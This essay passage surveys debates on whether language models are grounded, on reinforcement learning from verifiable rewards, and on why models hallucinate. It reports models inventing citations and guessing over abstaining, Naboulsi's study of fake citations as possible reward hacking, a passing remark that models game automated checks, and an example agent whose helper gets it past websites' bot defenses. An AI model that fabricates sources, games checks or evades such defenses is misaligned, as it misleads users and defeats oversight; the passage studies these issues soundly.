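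Floridi and colleagues don't dispute that a model's states may track features of the world, but they argue that the tracking depends on connections people had already made when they wrote the training text. This objection seems strange for Othello-GPT, because the board position follows from the moves no matter who wrote them down. It applies better to the taxi networks, which learned about the streets only from routes that the researchers had generated.

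### Two tokens for one book

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked for the link between a word and a scene. They used transcripts of conversations with young children that included notes on what was happening as well as what people said. A note might record that a child takes a book from her mother, and in the next line someone might say "book". They gave "book" one token in the notes and a separate token in speech. To the network these were as different as "book" and "giraffe", so it had to learn any link between them from the data. They trained small networks from scratch, five times each with different random starting points.

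The test resembles a fill-in-the-blank exercise. The scene says that a child asked for a new book, the child says "I love this", and the network predicts the next word. The researchers then swapped the book in the scene for a toy and checked how much less the network expected to hear "book". They did this for 100 common nouns, with ten contexts per noun and each of the other 99 nouns as the swap. For a noun $v$, the grounding information gain is

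$$G(v) = \mathbb{E}_{c,u}\left[\log \frac{P(v_{\text{speech}} \mid c,\, v_{\text{scene}})}{P(v_{\text{speech}} \mid c,\, u_{\text{scene}})}\right]$$

where $c$ is the context, $u$ is the noun swapped in, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over contexts and swaps. The gain is positive if seeing a book in the scene makes the spoken word "book" more likely than seeing something else does.

The gain grew throughout training in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Early in training, the number of text chunks containing both tokens helped predict a word's gain. Later that relationship weakened while the gain kept rising, which suggests that the networks had not just memorized which tokens tend to occur near each other. An older type of network, the LSTM, showed almost no gain. LSTMs compress all earlier text into a running summary and can't go back to a particular earlier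 word.

Wu and colleagues then looked for the parts responsible. A transformer contains attention heads, which fetch information from earlier tokens. Some of these, which they call aggregate heads, carried information from the book in the scene to the place where the network was about to predict the spoken word. After 20,000 training steps, the network had about seven aggregate heads on average. Switching them off raised surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right word, from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 4.76. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual in this field, switching off the aggregate heads cut the probability of the right word by more than half.

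The effect was smaller but still present when photographs replaced the written scene notes. The network received the photographs through a vision system trained only on images, and an image generator painted over the relevant object to make the mismatched version. Switching off aggregate heads late in training raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11.

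Floridi and colleagues reply that such a network has learned a pattern between two sets of representations without reaching the world beyond them. This is clearly right for the transcripts, since the scene notes are words that somebody typed. Wu and colleagues themselves say that this version can be seen as a study of symbol binding, meaning how symbols connect to one another. The reply is less obviously right for the photographs, because light from a real dog shaped the pixels. But Floridi and colleagues count even photographs and sensor readings as representations, so it is hard to think of an experiment that would change their minds. Coelho Mollo and Millière would agree that a link between a word and an image is not yet reference, but they think the image can still be part of a chain that connects the word to a dog.

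### Cojocariu on descriptions, frogs and Mars

In May 2026 Cojocariu attacked the two conditions directly, objecting in part that they only add another description. Cojocariu holds that organisms achieve grounding through experience, as a cat does when it tracks a mouse. On this view, language can describe grounding but cannot produce it, so a theory that lists causal relations and selection histories is just more language about grounding. This objection is too broad, because it would also count against a theory of digestion, which doesn't digest anything but can still be used to work out which animals have stomachs.

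Cojocariu has a better objection, based on what the selection favors. The frog was shaped by whether it ate or starved, whereas a language model's training selects for text that fits other text or satisfies human raters. The raters are connected to the world, but the model only has to match what they approve of. The frog's cells also stop firing when the fly is removed, while nothing in a finished model changes when the world does.

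Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. In their language, "outside" soon comes to mean a lethal near-vacuum, and "heavy" and "light" adjust to the weaker gravity. The model keeps suggesting that people step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing.

The example shows that a model's knowledge can go out of date, which is different from its words failing to refer to things. A hermit who has been out of contact since 1980 would be wrong about the price of bread but would still be talking about bread. In practice, a current chatbot would almost certainly stop mentioning fresh air once someone said they were on Mars. The example is also hard to reconcile with another of Cojocariu's conclusions, that no test carried out in language can distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of language. If that is so, a model could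 lack grounding without ever giving a wrong answer because of it, and a lack of grounding can't explain the wrong answers that models do give.

### Referring to things and getting them right

Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that reference doesn't require accuracy. A model that sometimes hallucinates can still have states that are about the world, as long as training selected them for carrying information about it. For example, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" can be false only because it is about Australia. In the model's invented court case, *Harrow v. Penlee Estates*, "Court of Appeal" refers to a real court, but the name of the case refers to nothing. Proving that the model's other words refer would not prevent it from inventing the case.

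If the theory is right, though, it greatly weakens one explanation of hallucination. Floridi and colleagues say that a model can't tell plausible sentences from true ones because it has no grounding. If a model has grounding and still makes up court cases, there must be some other reason.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the worrying possibility that training may produce states that track real features of the world but don't match human concepts. For example, a state that users assume represents trustworthy sources might actually track a formal style of writing, because the two usually go together. The model would do well until it was given a formally written forgery.

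On this view, a text-only model's entire connection to the world comes from people, but that doesn't mean people have to keep maintaining it. Someone who learned about uranium at school can still think about it long after the teacher has died, although without outside news they will miss later discoveries. A model trained once on text is in the same situation. It needs new information about anything that changes, but the two conditions don't require a person to write it.

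## The view that checks, tools and experience can replace people

People learn about the world from one another and by trying things and seeing what happens. A cook who misreads a recipe notices the mistake when the cake comes out flat, even if nobody mentions it. Some researchers think that AI systems can learn this way too, and that they will then need much less human text and judgement.

The best-known statement of this view is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by Silver and Sutton (2025). Both specialize in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward.

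### Why human data might set a ceiling

Silver and Sutton argue that training on human data can make a system competent at most things people do, but probably not better than people at many of them. Developers have already used most of the text that could improve a strong model, or soon will. Existing text also lacks results that people have not yet found, such as proofs of new theorems.

A subtler limit of human feedback is that it can depend on how well people predict results. Suppose an expert rates an AI system's cake recipes before anyone has baked them. Training then favors the recipes she expects to be good. If a recipe is much better than it looks, she will give it a low rating, and training will steer the system away from it. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement". They want rewards to be "grounded", meaning that they come from what happens next. Here, someone would eat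 the cake and report whether it was tasty. That person would still be giving feedback, but would be reporting a result instead of predicting it.

Other grounded rewards don't depend on anyone's opinion. A fitness assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, and a system that designs materials could learn from simulated tensile strength. Silver and Sutton also list profit and likes, but a false story can bring in either as easily as a true one, so a reward can come from the world without favoring accuracy. They expect users to help choose the signals, with a little human data guiding a great deal of independent learning. If someone asked to get fitter, a separate neural network would turn that goal into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the mixture if the user was dissatisfied.

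Silver and Sutton also point out that human text can hold a system back. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have reasoned like Newton. More text from the same period wouldn't have corrected either. People got past those ideas by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton think that an AI system that can't test what it learned from people will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". This is a good argument that somebody has to run experiments, but a weaker one that the AI system has to, since people could run them and write up the results for the next model, as they do now.

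### AlphaZero and the limits of games

AlphaZero, from 2017, is the clearest case of a system that learned without human examples. Its developers gave it the rules of chess, shogi or Go, and it played against itself, starting with more or less random moves. Its only feedback was the result of each game. Google DeepMind's *Is Human Data Enough?*, a podcast episode with Silver, contrasts AlphaZero with language models, which depend on human data and feedback. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaZero discovered new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

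People did give AlphaZero the rules of its games, and those rules determine who has won. Most situations in life have no rules that define success so clearly. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that systems like AlphaZero never moved from simulations to open-ended problems, and that the field largely turned to models trained on human data because those could attempt a much wider range of tasks. They hope to combine that range with AlphaZero's way of learning.

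### Eight attempts at one problem

Mathematics and programming are the subjects most like board games, because software can often check the answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists checks such as whether an answer is correct, how many tests a program passes, whether a proof is valid and what score a simulator gives.

Suppose a developer wants to train a language model on a competition problem whose answer is 204. The model writes eight solutions, with enough randomness that they differ. A program compares each final answer with 204 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In a widely used method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the next step is to work out how each attempt did compared with the group:

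$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts, and $A_i$ is the attempt's "advantage". If two of the eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt has an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one has $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. The method also limits how much one update can change the model.

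Rare successes count for more. If only one of the eight attempts had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65. But if none or all of them pass, every reward equals the average and there is nothing to learn from. (The formula then gives 0/0, which the software treats as zero.)

The program checks only the final answer, so training also reinforces any bad steps in a solution that happens to reach 204. The model learns only from solutions it wrote itself, and nobody shows it a better one.

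### DeepSeek-R1 and problems with known answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method. The company took a pretrained model and, without first training it on worked solutions, had it make 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per round, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 rounds. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in a fixed format. The share of problems that the resulting model, R1-Zero, solved on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew longer, and it increasingly went back over its own steps, often after writing "wait".

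R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the reward did not discourage this. For the main model, R1, Guo and colleagues had human annotators rewrite some of the reasoning in a more natural style. For general questions, where no simple rule can check the reply, they used a second model to score how helpful it was.

They left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because it was too hard to determine whether a proof was correct. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof avoids this problem by writing proofs in a formal language, so a program can check every step. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof started with around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more.

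### A model that sets its own problems

DeepSeek took its mathematics problems from exams and competitions written by people. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without human-written problems too, by having one model both invent programming puzzles and solve them.

Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output. For example, the program might square a number. In one kind of puzzle, the model gets the program and the input 3, and has to predict the output, 9. In another, it gets the program and the output 9, and has to find an input that works. Both 3 and −3 are right, so Python runs the program on the model's answer and checks whether the output is 9. In the third kind, the model gets a few inputs and outputs with a short description and has to write the program, which Python then tests on further examples.

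Python also vets the puzzles. It runs each proposed program, rejects it if it crashes, and runs it again to make sure that the output stays the same. The model then attempts the puzzle several times. If $\bar{r}$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for inventing the puzzle is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

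A puzzle that the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one that it solves only once earns 0.875. Trivial and impossible puzzles earn nothing. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest puzzles that the model can still sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favoring moderate difficulty.

The only example they supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised the average score of a seven-billion-parameter model already specialized in code from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics tests, although all its puzzles were about code. Across coding and mathematics, it scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training, because the starting model's developers had already pretrained it on a great deal of human writing.

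### Learning from video and from robots

Code and mathematics are a small part of the world. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, that machines also need a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and how different actions would change it. Babies learn, mostly by watching, that unsupported objects fall. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because she already knows a lot about how things move. LeCun proposed that machines should learn from video in a similar way. They would predict an abstract description of the scene rather than every pixel, since nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. They would then use those predictions to compare possible actions before choosing one.

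Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, objects that models of the physical world cover too little, because an AI system's actions also affect people. A system that has learned only how objects move might predict that a pushed glass will fall, but not that cancelling a dinner will offend the host. Worden therefore thinks a world model must include people's relationships and states of mind. Video shows some of this, but people's written accounts of one another are probably a richer source, so such a model might still need human text.

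Robots can learn from acting as well as watching, although SayCan's language model did not. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, are different. Developers train these models on camera images, language, and records of the robot's body position and movements. At least some of the models' internal states therefore exist because they help the robot get the right result, such as a cup on a shelf. This is what Coelho Mollo and Millière require for reference.

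Much of this data still comes from people, who steer robots by remote control while software records the movements. But a person who guides a robot's hand towards a cup isn't describing the cup. If the cup slips, the recording includes the slip, whatever the person believed about cups.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that a system doesn't need a body, even a simulated one, to be intelligent. They define intelligence as motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. In their view, prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict text extremely well from statistics alone. The other three abilities do need it. To pursue a goal, a system has to rank some states of its surroundings above others, and symbols alone don't provide that ranking.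 To learn what causes what, it has to act and observe what changes. But its surroundings can be digital, as long as they follow consistent rules. For example, an agent can learn about cause and effect by deleting a file and finding that a program no longer runs.

Their main example is an agent whose goal is to make a certain amount of money online. It could fix other people's code or sell small software tools, then do more of whatever earned most. A human helper transfers money and gets the agent past websites' defenses against bots, but only on its instructions.

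The example supports their claim about bodies much better than the claim that AI can do without people, because the helper and most of the customers are people. Ma and Narayanan count reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a kind of grounding, because it gives a model information about which answers are better. They treat people as one source of grounding among several.

They accept that intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies, because it is hard to build a digital environment as rich and consistent as the physical world, but they regard this as only a practical difficulty. They also accept that a system without a body might lack physical intuition, but say that intelligence doesn't require it. Someone who thinks that knowing how to catch a ball is part of intelligence will reject their definition, and therefore their argument.

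### The human text underneath

Most of these systems start from human text. DeepSeek's base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, mainly from web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues say this exposure enables it to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning can pick out the good ones. When they first tried the method on smaller base models, it brought no meaningful improvement on AIME problems. AlphaProof also combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning method, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. A good start matters because a model that began by writing random text would almost never produce a correct solution in its eight attempts, so every advantage would be zero.

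People also write the checks, including Python, the proof checkers and the answer keys, and the method is much less useful where nobody has written one. *SARL* (2026) calls this a "bottleneck of verifiability". *Echo* (2026) considers an agent working in a setting such as someone's digital workspace, where it can observe what its action changed but gets no automatic signal of whether the change achieved the task's real purpose. *Echo* proposes learning from users' own refinements, so the check again depends on people.

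Defenders can reply that, as with the server-room sensor, people need to do this work only once. A proof checker can then check a hundred million proofs. AlphaProof generated about a thousand proofs for every human one it started with. Unlike a human rater's reward, the checker's verdict doesn't depend on what anyone believes. It will accept a correct proof of a conjecture even if its programmers are convinced the conjecture is false. This reply is convincing for proofs and for much of programming, leaving aside how often models game the checks. It doesn't help with *Echo*'s agent, whose success depends on what a person wanted.

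It is less clear whether a system could also start without human text. AlphaZero did, but only in games. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to do so more widely, with "no pre-training, no human data", according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* by Sequoia Capital, which has invested in the company. The company will presumably need environments in which an untrained system sometimes earns a reward, as a beginner at chess sometimes beats another beginner.

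### New abilities, or old ones used more reliably

If training can reinforce only solutions that a model already sometimes finds, it may not add any new abilities. Researchers test this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@256 is the chance that at least one of 256 attempts does. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@256, the trained model is probably just more reliable at solving problems the original could already solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier study that often found this pattern, and sometimes found that training had reduced the range of problems a model could solve in many attempts. The paper's explanation is that the model never solves the problems that most need new ways of reasoning, so it gets no learning signal from them. The paper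 argues that a curriculum, which introduces problems in a planned order, can overcome this limit.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training does create new abilities, by strengthening small skills that combine into longer solutions. For example, suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. The solution succeeds with probability $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million, so even 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the solution succeeds with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. The model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach, although it could already do each step some of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined.

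Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied which parts of a solution account for the improvement. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with verifiable rewards, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the original model write the solutions, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens and raised the score to 18.4%, about 90% of the gain from training. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, produced 35% of the gain alone. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model only 61.4%, apparently because the trained model's solutions were less varied.

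The "Alright" result suggests that the original model already had some of the ability to solve these problems. But a few tokens can matter a great deal, so needing only a few does not mean that the model nearly knew how to solve them. A beginner who was given two moves per game by a chess master would win far more often without having known how to play that well. The borrowed tokens also changed what came after them, since the combined solutions were nearly twice as long as the original model's. Zhang and colleagues describe the question of new abilities as still debated, and their experiments used only small models.

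Whether a model does more than recombine steps from human writing matters less for its dependence on people than it may seem. Even a model that only recombines such steps can reach a result that nobody has written down, as Claude did with its attack on the HAWK signature scheme. If the result is a formal proof or a working program, an automatic check can confirm it wherever the steps came from.

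## The view that invented facts come from statistics and scoring

A proof checker can't verify when somebody was born. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

They think such answers have two ordinary causes. A model that has learned to predict text well will give some probability to plausible false statements that it can't tell from true ones. Developers then test the model under rules that favor a guess over "I don't know".

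### Why a good predictor writes false statements

The argument starts with a task that is easier than writing text. A model only has to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. Half of the statements come from the same source as the training text, which Kalai and colleagues assume is free of errors. The other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are $|\mathcal{E}|$ plausible errors, a statement counts as valid when its probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and as invalid otherwise.

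Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

$\text{err}$ is the probability that the model produces an error when it writes, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"). $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements, which is usually far smaller than $|\mathcal{E}|$. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total probability the source of the training text gives to them.

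The proof has two cases, because the model can fail the test on errors above the threshold or on valid statements below it. In the first case, the model must write those errors fairly often, since each has a probability of more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. In the second, if many valid statements fall below the threshold, the model must put a lot of probability there, give or take $\delta$. Little of that probability can go to valid statements, because they are few compared with errors and each gets at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rest goes to errors.

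For example, suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364 because there are 364 wrong dates. Every date falls just below it, so the model classifies them all as invalid. This is correct for the false half of the test and incorrect for the true half, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. With $\delta = 0$, the bound is $1 - 1/364$, or about 99.7%, which is almost exactly how often a random date would be wrong.

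The bound is useful only if $\delta$ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. If the model gave too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the gap. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text in which people state birthdays.

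### If one birthday in five appears only once

Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, but someone else's may appear only in an obituary, and most people's don't appear at all. To estimate how much is missing, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

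Similarly, suppose that 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once. About 20% of further birthday statements from the same sources would then be about people whose birthdays aren't in the text. A calibrated base model (one that has only been pretrained) gives roughly that much probability to such statements and can only guess the dates, so we should expect it to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

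The "about" covers some correction terms. If $\text{sr}$ is the share of the $N$ training examples that are the only one about their subject, then with 99% probability

$$\text{err} \ \ge\ \text{sr} - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, a share of 20% gives an error rate of at least 18%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get close to this lower bound.

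The model may have memorized every birthday that was mentioned only once. The number of these birthdays serves only to estimate how many others are missing from the training data.

The birthday result covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Models also fail for other reasons. DeepSeek-V3 said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, although the question contains everything needed for the right answer. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, spells out the word and finds one. Kalai and colleagues say DeepSeek-V3 made this mistake because it is a poor model for the task. They add that a model may also repeat false statements from its training text.

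### Why the guessing survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning could in principle train a model to answer "I don't know" when asked about unfamiliar birthdays. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 times, so guessing scores slightly higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined scored answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but its rubric may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains an invented fact.

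Two models with identical knowledge would therefore get different scores if one of them always guessed, and the guesser would rank higher. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination would change much while the main ones reward guessing. They would change the main ones. The instructions for each question would state a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

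$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$.

At $t = 0.5$, a mistake loses 1 point. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, so it is worth giving. At $t = 0.9$, a mistake loses 9 points. The same answer has an expected score of $0.6 - 3.6 = -3$, so the model should say "I don't know". An answer with a 95% chance of being right would be worth giving, at $0.95 - 0.45 = 0.5$. Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring is the case $t = 0$, where mistakes lose no points. Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long had penalties of this kind.

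The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't prove that these tests make models guess. That also depends on how much developers train towards test scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put the claim about scoring in the title of the paper's *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

A better rule might also be hard to follow. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent rule in training, notes that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model knows how likely it is to be right. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt to train one model to follow any threshold failed, apparently because mixing so many thresholds made the training signal too noisy.

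One can also state the rule to a finished model. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) did this with Claude, Gemini and GPT models at $t = 0.9$. The paper warns that the instruction also reminds a model that it can decline, so a change in behavior may not come from the penalty.

### Three theorems about unavoidable hallucination

The birthday result extends an earlier one by Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They consider statements like "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". Such a sentence is a sensible prediction on a phone keyboard, but nearly every sentence of this kind that a model made up would be false. With 99% probability,

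$$\text{hallucination rate} \ \ge\ \text{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\text{MF}$ is the share of facts that appear once among $n$ training documents. If half of all lunch reports appear once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes.

This theorem assumes an unchanging world, error-free training text and a model that writes without a prompt. It also assumes that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. The last assumption excludes statements that a model could work out, such as whether 17 is less than 252,395.

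Kalai and Vempala add that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references to publications, since most real ones appear in several places. The same is presumably true of well-known court cases, so the invented precedent, *Harrow v. Penlee Estates*, needs another explanation, such as a network too small to store every reference or training that rewards confident answers.

Three years later, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They found that it mostly couldn't. What matters in this setting is how much new text the model produces. Let $g(U)$ be the probability that the model writes a statement absent from its training text, which they call its innovation rate, and let $g(H)$ be the probability that it writes a false one. Then with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$,

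$$g(H) \ \ge\ g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\varepsilon\,|U|}\right)$$

where $K$ is the largest possible number of true statements and $|U|$ is the number of unseen ones. If $K$ is a millionth of $|U|$, one can be 99% sure that at least 99.99% of what the model newly says is false. More training data doesn't help unless it makes the model say fewer new things.

The theorem leaves open the possibility that models can make discoveries, because it still assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Claude's attack on the HAWK signature scheme was new and correct because it followed from the scheme's design, and the theorem doesn't cover cases like that. Das and Srivastava also ran a small experiment with very simple models, which choose each word based on at most the previous six, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of generated sentences that were new closely tracked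 the share that judges didn't accept as reviews. They say it is unclear whether this holds for modern language models, which do much more than recombine short runs of words.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use an argument from the theory of computation that needs neither calibration nor arbitrary facts. It assumes that a model is a computer program that always gives an output, that it learns only from examples of questions with their answers, and that every question has one correct answer. List all the models, in every state of training, as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$ and all possible questions as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ Now define the "truth" $f$ so that the correct answer to question $i$ differs from the one model $i$ gives:

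$$f(s_i) \ne h_i(s_i)$$

Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question. A variation makes each model wrong about infinitely many.

The proof works by choosing the truth after looking at the models' answers. It shows that no model could be right under every possible truth, but it doesn't estimate how often a model will be wrong about the actual world. Xu and colleagues do identify some real tasks that exceed any fixed limit on computing time. One is listing every string of $n$ letters using only A and B, since the list doubles in length with each extra letter.

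The results differ in whether a model can escape by abstaining or by using outside tools:

| Result | Abstaining | Outside tools |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala | Avoids errors, but makes the model miscalibrated | Looking facts up can help, even in a database built from the training text |
| Kalai and colleagues | Counts as a valid answer; abstaining more than the training text does makes the model miscalibrated | Search helps when it finds the answer; otherwise right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess |
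| Das and Srivastava | Works only if the model never says anything new | The theorem leaves them out; feedback on the model's output may help |
| Xu and colleagues | Works only if the model never answers a question outside its training data | The theorem no longer applies, though tools may not work for every task |

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, holding that no present architecture, size or training method can overcome hallucination. Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample. A program that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. By Xu and colleagues' definition, even the calculator would hallucinate relative to a "truth" in which 3 + 8 is not 11, but this doesn't matter in practice.

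The disagreement is partly about whether a refusal is a failure. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) counts it as one, using the request "Generate a grammatically correct sentence that you are incapable of generating". A refusal leaves that task undone, but it doesn't mislead anyone. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, accepts that no model will answer every question correctly, because some questions have no available answer, but denies that models must therefore make things up. This seems right, and the theorems don't contradict it.

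### Fake citations and the reward for looking well sourced

If pretraining doesn't force a model to invent references, later training may be what leads it to do so. A rater who doesn't look up the sources may prefer an answer with two invented citations to an honest answer with none. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Naboulsi preregistered the study, publishing the predictions and planned analysis before collecting the answers.

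The study used 900 questions about American federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. A third had well-known sources, a third had real but rarely cited ones, and a third had no correct source. The main comparison involved twelve versions of openly available models from three families. Each family included a base model and versions from three later stages of training, so Naboulsi could see how the same model changed during training.

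Every model answered every question under four prompts. The first contained only the question, and the second added a request for at least two citations. The third included a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than citing a wrong source, and the fourth included a request for a long answer, with no mention of sources. The models produced 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. Software looked up the citations in databases of papers and court opinions, and a language model with web search reviewed all those the software couldn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it had at least one fake citation.

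Asking for citations raised the fine-tuned models' estimated rate of fabricated answers from 34% under the plain prompt to 74%, while the base models' rate fell from 9% to under 1%. Asking for a long answer raised the fine-tuned models' rate only to 45%, so length alone doesn't explain the rise to 74%. When Naboulsi added three more models, the fine-tuned group's rate still rose with the request for citations, from 35% to 75%. The fall among base models did not hold up, because the rate for the added base model, Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 48% to 72%.

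The base models' low rates are not a sign of honesty, because a model that cites less will tend to have fewer answers with at least one fake citation. One base model gave a citation in only about 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for its final version.

Training stage also mattered a great deal. On questions with obscure sources, the estimated rate rose from 5% in base models to 57% at the final stage. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest on these questions, because a real source is hard to recall and a model is more likely to invent one. With fifteen models, the rise was instead slightly less steep on these questions than on others. Most of the increase had also appeared by the first stage of fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and is not rewarded for pleasing people. This weakens the case that rewards are the main cause, though the examples may have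 taught the models to cite.

Naboulsi also built a crude automatic judge that scored answers only on surface features, such as the number of citations and whether the author names looked plausible. It chose the fine-tuned model's answer 86% of the time, but only 52%, almost no preference, when the answers had the same number of citations. A reward based on counting sources would therefore favor models that fabricate more, but the study doesn't show that anyone trained these models with such a reward.

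Naboulsi's conclusion is "possibly, but not proven". The models may simply be following instructions to produce two citations, even when they can't supply real ones. To distinguish this from reward hacking, someone would have to change the reward during training and see whether the fakes decrease. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because in a sample that Naboulsi checked by hand, the automated process caught about 78% of the fakes and sometimes labeled real sources as fake. The difference between base and fine-tuned models still held across several ways of analyzing the data.

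### Whether a missing link to the world is needed

None of these explanations involves grounding. The bounds depend on how much the training text leaves out and how closely the model imitates that text, so they would apply whether or not the model's words refer to things.

A historian working from a parish register with missing pages is in a similar position. If she had to fill the gaps with plausible baptism entries, nearly all of them would be wrong, even though she has as much contact with the world as anyone. She avoids these errors by writing "unknown" instead.

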